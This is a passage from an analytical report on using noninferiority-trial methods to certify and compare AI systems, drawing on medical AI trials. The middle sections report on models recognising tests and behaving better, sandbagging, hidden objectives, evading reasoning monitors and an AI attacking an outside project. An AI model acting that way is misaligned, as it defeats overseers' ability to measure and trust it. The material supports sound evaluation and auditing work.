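The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking a chatbot the same question 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Varied questions may not help much if the developer's staff wrote them all, since real callers may be frightened, vague or speaking a second language.

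### A proposal to certify AI statistically

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose expressing acceptable risk as a maximum failure rate. They point out that none of the major AI frameworks specifies how often a high-risk system may fail. A public authority would first set the rate and define the conditions in which it applies, such as a camera's view of the road with a given amount of glare. The developer would then have to show, by sampling, that the system stays below that rate.

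The sampling method starts with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photo of a pedestrian. The software makes many slightly altered copies and, for each copy, records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the software uses the curve to estimate how often the system would misclassify such copies. It repeats this for many inputs, averages the estimates and adds an allowance for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is below the authority's limit. The tester doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

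The first step is the better part of the proposal because the limit would be public and fixed in advance, like a good performance margin. The second step works much less well for very rare failures. Levy and Perl take their example, an automatic braking system, from a field where failures have severe consequences, and they borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. They present no measured result for this system. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ photos, which would take a computer processing a million a second more than 60,000 years. Simply counting failures would require about 4.6 billion trials, all without a failure, which the same computer could finish in under 80 minutes. The hard part would be collecting billions of independent and realistic road scenes.

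Units are also a problem, because a limit per hour is not the same as a limit per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of one in a billion images would mean a misread image about every 9,300 hours, though one misread image needn't cause a crash.

A more basic gap is that the method samples only images the system already gets right, and measures whether small disturbances spoil those answers. A braking system that never recognised people in wheelchairs could still earn a certificate, because photos of them would not enter the calculation.

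Levy and Perl report that the method's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. This is useful support for the method where the acceptable failure rate is a few per cent, but little support where it is one in a billion. They acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. Language models pose a further difficulty because their scores often don't follow the bell curve when the software introduces typing errors. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a regulator would do better to require about 3,000 realistic cases without a failure, or more cases if a few failures occur.

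### Which harms can wait until after release

The two-step diabetes rule could suit AI better than it suited drugs, because a widely used system builds up evidence quickly. For the triage line, with one serious error per 1,000 calls, ruling out a ratio of 1.8 takes about 122,000 calls in total, and ruling out 1.3 takes about 611,000. A national service with 10 million calls a year handles 611,000 in just over three weeks.

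The same speed makes a wrong approval more dangerous. An AI that caused 40% more serious errors than nurses would have about a 28% chance of passing the first test, but almost no chance of passing the second. If the service gave this AI all its calls after the first test, callers would suffer about 4,000 extra serious errors a year. If it instead randomly assigned about 300,000 calls to the AI and as many to nurses, there would be about 120 extra errors before the second result came in. The service also needs nurses to keep taking some calls, because otherwise it can't calculate the ratio of the AI's error rate to theirs.

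Whether a harm can wait for the second step depends more on how much of it can build up before somebody notices and stops it than on whether it is reversible. Fatal heart attacks are irreversible, but the FDA still let companies settle part of the question about them after approval. A moderate increase in individual errors can wait if the errors come to light within days, the regulator caps the number of uses, and the service can go back to its old method. Mistakes that officials can fully correct, such as a benefit payment that arrives two weeks late, can also wait.

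Regulators need evidence about other harms before release. A screening program that misses slow-growing cancers might look safe for years, so its developer should test it on old scans from patients whose later health is known. A faulty update could cause the same dangerous mistake on the same night in every hospital using the system. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never find out why, and so never complain. If a frontier model could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands, monitoring might detect the problem only after the attack, and by then people could have downloaded copies that nobody can recall.

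The second step also has to be compulsory, because drug companies have left many promised follow-up studies unfinished. A regulator could avoid this by giving the AI an approval that expires on a fixed date unless the developer has ruled out the smaller increase in harm by then.

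## Checking that the test could have detected a difference

An AI system can pass a comparison because it is nearly as good as its comparator, or because the test could not have detected a difference. Similarly, two drugs may look equally effective in a study because neither worked, so a 1985 regulation that the FDA quotes calls for companies to give reasons to believe that the drugs worked in that study.

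When a superiority trial finds a difference, that result shows the trial had assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference. Because a noninferiority trial succeeds by finding little or no difference, it needs evidence of assay sensitivity other than its result.

### Past evidence, constancy and quality

The FDA wants three kinds of evidence that a trial could have detected a difference. Earlier trials should have regularly shown that the comparator beats a placebo. The new trial should resemble those trials closely enough for the comparator to work as well as it did then (the constancy assumption). And the investigators should have run the new trial well enough not to hide a real difference.

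Even a useful drug can fail to show a significant benefit in most of its trials. Of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after heart attacks, only a few showed one. The international guideline, published in the US as the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), accepts only a superiority result if such failures are more than occasional and nobody can explain them.

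Constancy can fail when other treatments improve. ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the usual treatment, and the FDA says it does not know whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect when patients also take those drugs. Investigators should therefore compare the old and new trials on who took part, what other treatment they received, the dose of the comparator and how doctors measured the outcome.

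AI comparators can go out of date faster. The approved reading aid in the earlier example raised radiologists' sensitivity from 70% to 80%, which led to a margin of 3 points. If better scanners have since raised unaided sensitivity to 78%, and sensitivity with the aid is still 80%, the aid adds only 2 points. A rival that adds nothing would be 2 points worse, which is within the margin. The EMA expects a stricter margin when a company can foresee such changes. It also warns that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently than the company assumed.

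### Why careless work helps a product pass

Schumi and Wittes write that noninferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial so muddled that half the patients in each group get the other group's drug. Both groups then get the same mix of drugs, so their results will be about the same. A superiority trial would fail, but a noninferiority trial would very probably succeed, however bad the new drug was. More generally, if a share f of each group gets the wrong product, the gap between the groups shrinks to (1 − 2f) times its real size.

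Poor compliance also shrinks the gap. Suppose the reading aid still adds 10 points when radiologists look at it, and a rival aid adds nothing. The table shows what happens when only some radiologists in each group consult their aid. Each trial has 3,740 cancers per group, and the noninferiority margin is 3 points.

| Radiologists who consult the aid | Gap between the aids | Chance of showing that the old aid beats no aid | Chance that the useless aid passes as noninferior |
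|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | over 99% | almost 0% |
| One in five | 2 points | 48% | 16% |
| One in ten | 1 point | 16% | 48% |
| None | 0 points | 2.5% | 81% |

The rival's developer has much less reason than the old aid's developer had to make sure that radiologists use the old aid. FDA guidance makes the same point about drug companies, although a company that believes its drug is better than the comparator still has an incentive to run a good trial.

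Doctors can also hide a difference by compensating for it. The EMA's example is extra medication, which patients on the weaker drug may need more often. In an AI trial, nurses who distrust a new triage system might double-check its advice and correct most of its mistakes. Callers would then do as well as before, but only until the nurses checked less carefully or the service cut their number. The developer should record how often staff overrule each system, because a much higher rate for the new one would reveal this.

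Some carelessness makes a good drug more likely to fail. If a nurse reads blood pressure imprecisely, the average difference between the groups stays the same, but the readings scatter more and the confidence interval gets wider. A regulator should worry most about errors that make the two groups alike.

Investigators might address the problem by analysing only the patients who took their assigned drug properly. Schumi and Wittes prefer to run the trial well and analyse everyone, though they note that American and European regulators are interested in both analyses. An AI developer could report results for all cases and, separately, for cases where staff used the product. If the new system looks much worse in the second analysis, low use probably hid its weakness in the first.

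### Depression, pain and a troubled antibiotic

Some diseases make good trials hard to run. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, companies registered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the FDA, which judged only 38 of them positive. The benefits may have been small, the trials may have been insensitive, or both. Whatever the reason, if a new antidepressant matched an old one in a trial without a placebo, it is possible that neither would have beaten a placebo in that trial.

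Pain trials have a similar problem. *Accurate pain reporting training diminishes the placebo response* links their high failure rate to highly variable patient-reported outcomes and strong placebo responses. *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials* suggests compensating by using the highest dose patients can tolerate, measuring pain more consistently and studying one specific condition instead of a mixture.

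For years the FDA accepted noninferiority trials of antibiotics for infections that often clear up without treatment. Suppose 70% of patients with sinusitis recover within two weeks without treatment, and 80% do so with an established antibiotic. A new pill that did nothing would be 10 points worse than the antibiotic, so it could easily pass a large trial whose margin allowed it to be up to 15 points worse. According to *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the FDA's antibiotic guidance did not advise companies to justify such margins scientifically before 2001.

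The danger became clear with telithromycin (Ketek), an antibiotic the FDA approved in April 2004 for pneumonia, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. By the spring of 2006, FDA staff had linked it to 12 cases of acute liver failure in the US, including four deaths and one transplant, according to the FDA's *Safety Synopsis for December 14-15, 2006 Ketek Advisory Committee* (2006). Doctors were reporting liver failure three to four times as often per prescription as for two other antibiotics, although such reports don't measure the true risk. The staff worried more that nobody knew how much the drug helped with sinusitis and bronchitis, because the evidence came from noninferiority trials in diseases that often resolve by themselves.

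In February 2007 the FDA removed both uses from the label and kept pneumonia, according to its *Questions and Answers on Ketek (telithromycin)*. Guidance documents in 2007 and 2008 then warned that noninferiority trials might not be able to show that a drug works for sinusitis, bronchitis flare-ups or ear infections. The evidence of benefit had been weak since approval, but this led to action only after a serious side effect emerged.

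Some specialists think the FDA overreacted. *The future of antibiotics* calls the resulting trial standards infeasible and criticizes officials for seriously discussing placebo-controlled trials for pneumonia. The objection is strong for pneumonia, which was often fatal before antibiotics, but weak for sinusitis. Noninferiority trials remain the usual design for new antibiotics. *Reserve antibiotics* explains that standard drugs already cure most infections, so trials can rarely show that a new one is better.

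### How AI tests lose sensitivity

An AI benchmark that is too easy works like a sinusitis trial. Suppose 90% of the questions are so easy that two programs both get them all right. On the remaining 10%, the old program gets 80% right and the new one 40%. The new program is far worse on the hard questions, but its overall score is only 4 points lower, so it would pass a large enough test that allows a 5-point margin. Questions that neither program can answer have the same effect. To check for this, the developer can give the test to a much weaker program. If that program scores nearly as well as the others, the test can't separate good systems from bad ones.

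Programs may also have seen the test questions in training. Suppose the new program gets 92% on public cases and 81% on newly collected ones, while the old program gets 90% and 88%. The new program is 2 points better on the public cases but 7 points worse on the new ones. The new cases might be slightly harder, but that would explain only about 2 points of the new program's 11-point drop, since the old program lost 2. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports a similar comparison, using fresh problems written to match a popular test. The worst-affected models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the fresh problems, but most leading models showed little sign of having memorised answers.

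Noisy grading also makes systems look alike. If a grader marks 20% of right answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers right, a real gap of 7 points shrinks to 4.2, which falls inside a 5-point margin. Two independent graders with these error rates would disagree on about 32% of answers, so having a second grader mark a few hundred answers would reveal the problem. Having the same AI model grade twice would not reveal it, because the model would probably repeat its mistakes.

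The answer key may also be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors. If the key gives the wrong answer to 6% of questions, a system that always answers correctly scores 94%, and one that scores 98% has probably memorised the key.

Testers can also miss an ability because they don't try hard enough to bring it out. This matters most when the developer wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous, because a half-hearted test will produce the low score the developer wants. Two models that solve 2% and 3% of hacking tasks at the first attempt might solve 10% and 45% with better tools and more time. Testers should report how scores change as they add effort. If scores are still climbing steeply when the test ends, the final figure probably understates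 what the model can do.

Training a model briefly on the task is a stronger way to bring out hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover their full ability without the password.

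### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves in a share p of real situations, recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, the test will measure a misbehaviour rate of p × (1 − r). A model that would misbehave 10% of the time in real use would misbehave in 5% of tests if it recognised half of them, and in 0.5% if it recognised 95%. A developer comparing two versions could therefore conclude that one behaves better when it is only better at recognising tests.

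Experimental evidence indicates that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that awareness of being tested made these actions less common and lack of awareness made them more common. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the fall.

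The same doubt applies to newer results. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. The institute's researchers later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The fall in attacks alone doesn't show whether Anthropic made the models safer or the models got better at recognizing this kind of scenario.

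Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A model that takes a hacking scenario for an exercise might attack more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt. The institute's researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and this did not lower the rate of attacks. Either the model was not relying on the target being fictional, or it didn't believe them. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume they know whether awareness of a test raises or lowers a score.

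OpenAI's latest release is closer to a noninferiority comparison. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or unauthorised actions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) relates that the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. Equal scores are less reassuring when awareness has risen. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 2% of tests, but the older one recognises 50% of tests and the newer one 75%. If both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, the rate of misbehaviour when they don't has doubled from 4% to 8%. The similar scores don't rule out such an increase, though OpenAI's figures don't show that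 one happened.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers can compare runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though the runs may differ in other respects. They can also gradually remove artificial details from the scenario. If misbehaviour then rises from 1% to 3% to 6%, the rate in real use may be higher still. Comparing test results with records of actual use is better, but this works only for models already in use and behaviour common enough to appear in the records.

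A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The number of times a model mentions being tested is therefore a minimum for how often it recognised a test, and a low count is weak evidence that it was unaware.

### Checks to require in advance

Drug regulators have a good way to check that a safety trial could have detected a side effect. When a company wants to show that its drug doesn't cause a particular side effect, E10 says that the trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does. For example, when companies test whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, they often give one group moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens an interval in the heartbeat. If the trial doesn't detect that effect, nobody should rely on it to clear the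 new drug.

The AI equivalent is a positive control, a system with a known fault that testers should find. A developer testing whether a model lies about unfinished work could include a copy trained to do so. The testers should not know which copy is which. They should also get some copies with no planted fault, because a tester who flags every copy will catch all the faulty ones without being able to tell them from the others.

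For tests of performance, a regulator could require a third arm that uses a system known to be weaker. This arm would serve the same purpose as the placebo group in a three-arm drug trial, which E10 recommends because it shows whether the trial can detect a difference. The weaker system should fall short of the comparator by about the margin, because a test that can detect a 30-point shortfall may still miss a 5-point one. With 3,740 cancers in each group and a comparator that finds 80% of them, the test would almost always detect a 5-point shortfall and would detect a 3-point shortfall 88% of the time.

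The third arm is easy to add when the test uses stored cases. In a live trial, investigators could use another idea from E10 and limit the no-treatment comparison to a short period at the start. For example, some radiologists might work without any aid for the first two weeks, provided a second reader checked their scans.

Test items should also be fresh, meaning the developer has never seen them and they have never been online. An independent body could collect them, keep them secure and retire each set after use. Fresh items address memorised answers but not evaluation awareness, because a model can still recognise a new test as a test.

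The EMA wants companies to describe in the trial protocol how they will assess sensitivity, and to report the assessment with the results. Without a placebo group, they must compare the comparator's results with those in earlier trials, along with the mix of patients, departures from the protocol and missing data. For a cancer-detection program, a regulator might set conditions like these before the test:

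- The comparator finds between 76% and 84% of cancers, in line with earlier studies.
- The known weaker program turns out worse than the comparator, with the whole confidence interval on the unfavourable side.
- Two independent graders disagree on no more than 5% of cases.
- The new program's lead over the comparator is no more than 3 points larger on public cases than on fresh ones.
- Results are missing for no more than 2% of cases.

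If the test misses one of these conditions, the regulator should treat a noninferior result as uninformative instead of letting the developer explain the problem away. Some sound tests will fail this rule. If a sound test has an independent 98% chance of meeting each condition, it will meet all five only about 90% of the time. A regulator could allow a quick retest of the part that failed, and could be more lenient when the new program's confidence interval is far from the margin.

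### Do auditors find planted faults?

Researchers have tried positive controls on AI auditors, with mixed results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its training data and internal workings succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. A regulator should therefore run the control with the same access that its auditors will have to the real product, because success with full access is weak evidence that auditors could find the same problem through a chat window alone.

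Deliberate underperformance seems harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, one team trained models to do badly on tests on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell them from normal models. Some of the underperforming models imitated a weaker model so well that questioning them revealed nothing. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

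Automated auditors would be cheaper, but in 2025 they were much less successful than the human teams. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent identified a planted hidden goal in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. Agents have improved since then, so regulators should measure current agents before relying on these figures.

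The detection rate determines how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is faulty. Suppose 10% of models have a serious hidden fault and auditors never raise false alarms. If they find 75% of faults, a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of being faulty. If they find only 13%, the chance is 8.8%, slightly below the 10% before the audit.

Estimating an auditor's detection rate takes more than one planted fault. An auditor who finds the only fault in a trial could have a true detection rate as low as 5%, based on a one-sided 95% confidence limit. To show a rate above 90% at the same confidence level, the auditor would have to find 29 out of 29.

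Even then, the rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted faults, auditing agents did better when researchers had instilled the fault through invented documents than when they had used examples of the behaviour. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training could be harder to find than either. A product that recognises audits might also hide its fault, even if the planted models did not. A regulator can narrow the gap between planted and real faults by having outsiders plant several kinds of fault using different methods, and by including models trained to behave well whenever they suspect a test.

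## What comparative trials of medical AI have done

Researchers have run noninferiority trials of AI on patients in ordinary care. One of the largest is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. As far as its researchers know, it was the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening.

### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The paper's trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could safely replace most of the second readings.

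A program called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, on riskier mammograms, marks around suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which was current practice. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the developer could not make current practice look worse by choosing weak readers for it.

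The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. The AI group could have at most 20% more of them. Lång and colleagues justify this margin only by saying that they considered the interplay between workload and interval cancers, and they don't explain why they chose 20% instead of 10%.

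At the comparison group's rate, a 20% margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Double reading finds about 44 more cancers per 100,000 women than single reading. Even if all of those would otherwise have become interval cancers, the margin would allow the loss of about 80% of the second reader's benefit. If fewer would have, the margin could exceed the whole benefit.

The trial also set an absolute minimum for the AI group's detection rate. After 80,000 women had joined, the researchers could have stopped the trial if that rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The rate was 6.1, against 5.1 with double reading. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the double-reading group. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimate that the avoided readings would have taken one radiologist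 4.6 months.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the double-reading group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI passed.

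The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, so the rates can be converted to counts of 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past the 1.20 limit. With so few interval cancers, the AI group needed about 11% fewer than the other group to pass, and it had 12% fewer. An AI system exactly as good as double reading would have had less than a one in four chance of passing.

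The researchers had expected the trial to have at least an 80% chance of success. By the usual formula, a trial of this size has that chance only if the AI reduces interval cancers by about a fifth. If the two methods were equally good, the trial would have needed about 940 interval cancers to have an 80% chance, and therefore more than half a million women.

Other results strengthen the case for the AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both. But most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The published figures imply that the AI group had about 76 more of these but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been so slow-growing that they would never have harmed anyone. In the earlier safety analysis, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers,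 which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and the other group had 38. Later screening rounds should show how much earlier detection helps.

MASAI is good evidence that this way of using AI is not much worse than double reading, and it probably finds more cancers that matter. The evidence is weaker for other hospitals, because the trial used one make of scanner and one AI program, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö, most of them very experienced, read all the mammograms.

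The trial suggests that comparative trials of this kind are feasible. Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening, only 127 opted out. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the research, so a small developer would not have had to fund it. However, the main result came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

### Coaching by app

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) compared referral to an AI coaching app with referral to a programme led by human coaches in 368 American adults with prediabetes. Participants who stayed below the diabetic range succeeded if they lost enough weight, combined a smaller weight loss with regular exercise, or lowered their haemoglobin A1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9%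 of the human-coached group had succeeded. The app would count as non-inferior if its success rate was less than 15 percentage points below that of human coaching, and the one-sided 95% confidence bound on the shortfall was 8.2 points.

The app passed comfortably, but only 32% of people succeeded with a human coach, so the 15-point margin would have allowed the app to lose nearly half of those successes. The trial had no group without coaching, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded anyway. If at least 17% would have, the margin was at least as large as the whole benefit of human coaching. The app would still have passed with a 10-point margin, but not with a 5-point one.

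The researchers gave the human-coached programme a fair chance. They covered its costs and paused recruitment when no course was due to start within 30 days, according to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*. Still, 93% of the app group started their programme, compared with 83% of the human-coached group. Convenience may therefore explain part of the app's success, and it is a real advantage if it lasts in normal use. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that the human-coached group did slightly better on one part of the outcome, with 20.0% losing at least 5% of their body weight compared with 16.9% of the app group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

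A physician who rated the trial for PREVENTION+, a McMaster University research service, thought the real question was how either programme compares with GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide. If doctors would otherwise prescribe those drugs, human coaching is the wrong comparator.

Weight and blood sugar matter to patients, but they are only predictors of diabetes and heart disease. A few AI trials have measured more final outcomes, such as death. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a superiority trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software warned doctors when a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Results in primary care are less encouraging. *Real-World Effectiveness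 of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* covers ten studies. Only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit.

### Trials that missed their margins

PROTEUS, a British trial, tested EchoGo, a program that helps doctors interpret stress echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart under strain). Doctors use these scans to decide which patients need angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *A PROspective Randomised Controlled Trial Evaluating the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the null hypothesis that doctors with EchoGo would be worse than doctors without it by at least 0.05 on the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The trial therefore needed evidence that EchoGo did not make doctors this much worse.

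The PROTEUS trial enrolled 2,341 patients at 20 hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports an AUROC for appropriate referrals of 0.63 with the AI and 0.55 without it. The AI group did better, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the AI did not meet the noninferiority criterion (*PROTEUS*, 2024).

Ultromics, EchoGo's developer, blames a shortage of angiography referrals. It says in *PROTEUS* that it had planned for about 15% of patients to be referred, but only about 8% were. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because with nearly twice as many referrals, the interval would have been only about a quarter narrower and its lower end would still have been around −0.13. The margin was also questionable in hindsight, because it was as large as the 0.05 by which doctors without the AI scored above chance.

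Ultromics suggests that the AI may help at hospitals that do few of these heart scans. A promising subgroup result in a failed trial justifies another trial in that subgroup, but not approval of the product. Two of the researchers founded Ultromics and own shares in it, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024), but they still published the disappointing result.

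A trial in medical education was also inconclusive. In *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, 386 participants trained on either real patient cases or cases written by AI, then took a ten-point test. The AI group scored 0.34 points lower on average, with an interval from 1.01 points lower to 0.34 points higher. The AI cases failed because the interval included shortfalls larger than the 0.5 points allowed. Scores varied so much that even AI cases as good as the real ones would have had only about a 30% chance of passing.

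Setting a separate margin for each type of error can also change whether a system passes. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports a trial that alternated between days when AI helped read ECGs and days when physicians read them alone. The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity in detecting a serious type of heart attack. The AI passed on sensitivity, where the lower end of the interval was −2.5 points, but failed on specificity, where it was −10.7.

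### Twenty-six crowns

The dental study *CrownGen* reached a more confident conclusion from much less evidence. It covered 26 restoration cases from 23 patients. For each case, an experienced technician designed the crowns by hand, and a technician with six months' experience finished a draft made by AI. Two dentists rated the designs on screen against four criteria, from 1 (needs a complete redesign) to 3 (ready to make with little or no adjustment). The average scores were 2.94 with AI and 2.93 without. The study concluded that the AI-assisted crowns were noninferior, using a margin of 0.10 points, or 5% of the scale's range.

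A loss of 0.10 points in the average rating is equivalent to one crown in 20 going from ready to make to needing a complete redesign. The researchers set the number of cases by what they could manage. About 95% of all ratings were 3, so the scale could hardly distinguish a good design from an excellent one.

The two designs got the same average score in every case on one criterion, how well the crown lines up with the other teeth. The confidence interval therefore had zero width, and the study reports noninferiority on that basis. But even after 26 ties in 26 cases, the true rate at which the scores differ could be as high as 11%. If the AI crown were one point worse in 11% of cases, it would score 0.11 points lower on average, which is more than the margin.

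The study gives better evidence that AI saves time. Designing a crown took an average of 740 seconds with AI and 900 without, even though the technician using AI was a beginner. However, the dentists judged only digital designs, so the study doesn't show whether the crowns would fit comfortably or last.

### How researchers justify their margins

These margins are hard to compare because each uses a different scale. The table shows how close each study came to its own limit.

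| Study | Largest loss allowed | Largest loss the interval left possible | Noninferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 20% more interval cancers | 18% more | Yes |
| Coaching app | 15 points fewer successes | 8.2 points fewer | Yes |
| PROTEUS | AUROC 0.05 lower | 0.22 lower | Not shown |
| AI-written teaching cases | 0.5 points lower | 1.01 points lower | Not shown |
| CrownGen, overall score | 0.10 points lower | About 0.01 lower | Yes |

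Poorly explained margins are common across medicine. *Non-inferiority trials* reviewed 168 articles in major medical journals and found that 98% stated their margin, but only 45% justified it, and 8% did so using results from past trials or statistical reviews. The more recent *Non-Inferiority Trials* found that about half justified their margin, so practice may have improved slightly.

*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* is an older review of 16 articles on digital health, which is closer to AI. Four of the articles set no specific margin, and another four did not justify theirs. Seven claimed noninferiority only because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. PROTEUS and the teaching trial avoided this mistake and reported that they had failed to show noninferiority.

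### The evidence behind authorised devices

Most medical AI reaches the market without a trial like MASAI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers 903 devices, 505 of which reported a clinical performance study. Only 41 of those studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and another 12 were randomised. Together, these two groups account for 6% of the devices. The true share could be higher, because about half of the 505 studies did not specify their design.

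*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 149 comparative studies among 691 devices, but only six randomised trials. Where a device's documents described how researchers collected the data, 83% of the studies used only existing records. Developers therefore compare their products with something fairly often, but seldom in live use.

Evidence about patients' health is scarcer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials and 12 to published results. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. The count of three is probably too low, because the researchers found registered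 trials through links in the FDA's documents, which could easily omit a trial that a university ran after the device went on sale. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of devices.

Many of these devices carry less risk than a program that decides who gets a second reading, and a tool that measures the size of an organ may not need a trial with death as the outcome. But testing on old records can miss serious problems. Abulibdeh and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had adopted. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

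### Which demands developers already meet

Researchers who run noninferiority trials of medical AI can meet several of a regulator's demands without much difficulty. MASAI, PROTEUS and the coaching trial all used current practice as the comparator and set a margin in advance. MASAI also set a minimum detection rate, and the ECG study had a separate margin for each type of error.

These trials rarely give a convincing reason for the size of the margin, although writing one takes almost no effort. MASAI could have related its 20% margin to the number of cancers that a second reader finds, and the coaching trial could have estimated how many people would succeed without a coach. The trials also rarely check whether the test could detect a difference. None of these three included a system known to be weaker, and MASAI has good evidence of assay sensitivity mainly because the AI found more cancers.

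Live trials and data on patients' outcomes are the most expensive evidence to demand, and very few authorised devices have them. Even with over 100,000 women, the MASAI trial passed only narrowly, and few developers could afford a trial that large on their own. A public screening service can run one much more easily because it already invites the women, employs the radiologists and learns from cancer registries which women later developed cancer.

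## Approving updates without letting small losses add up

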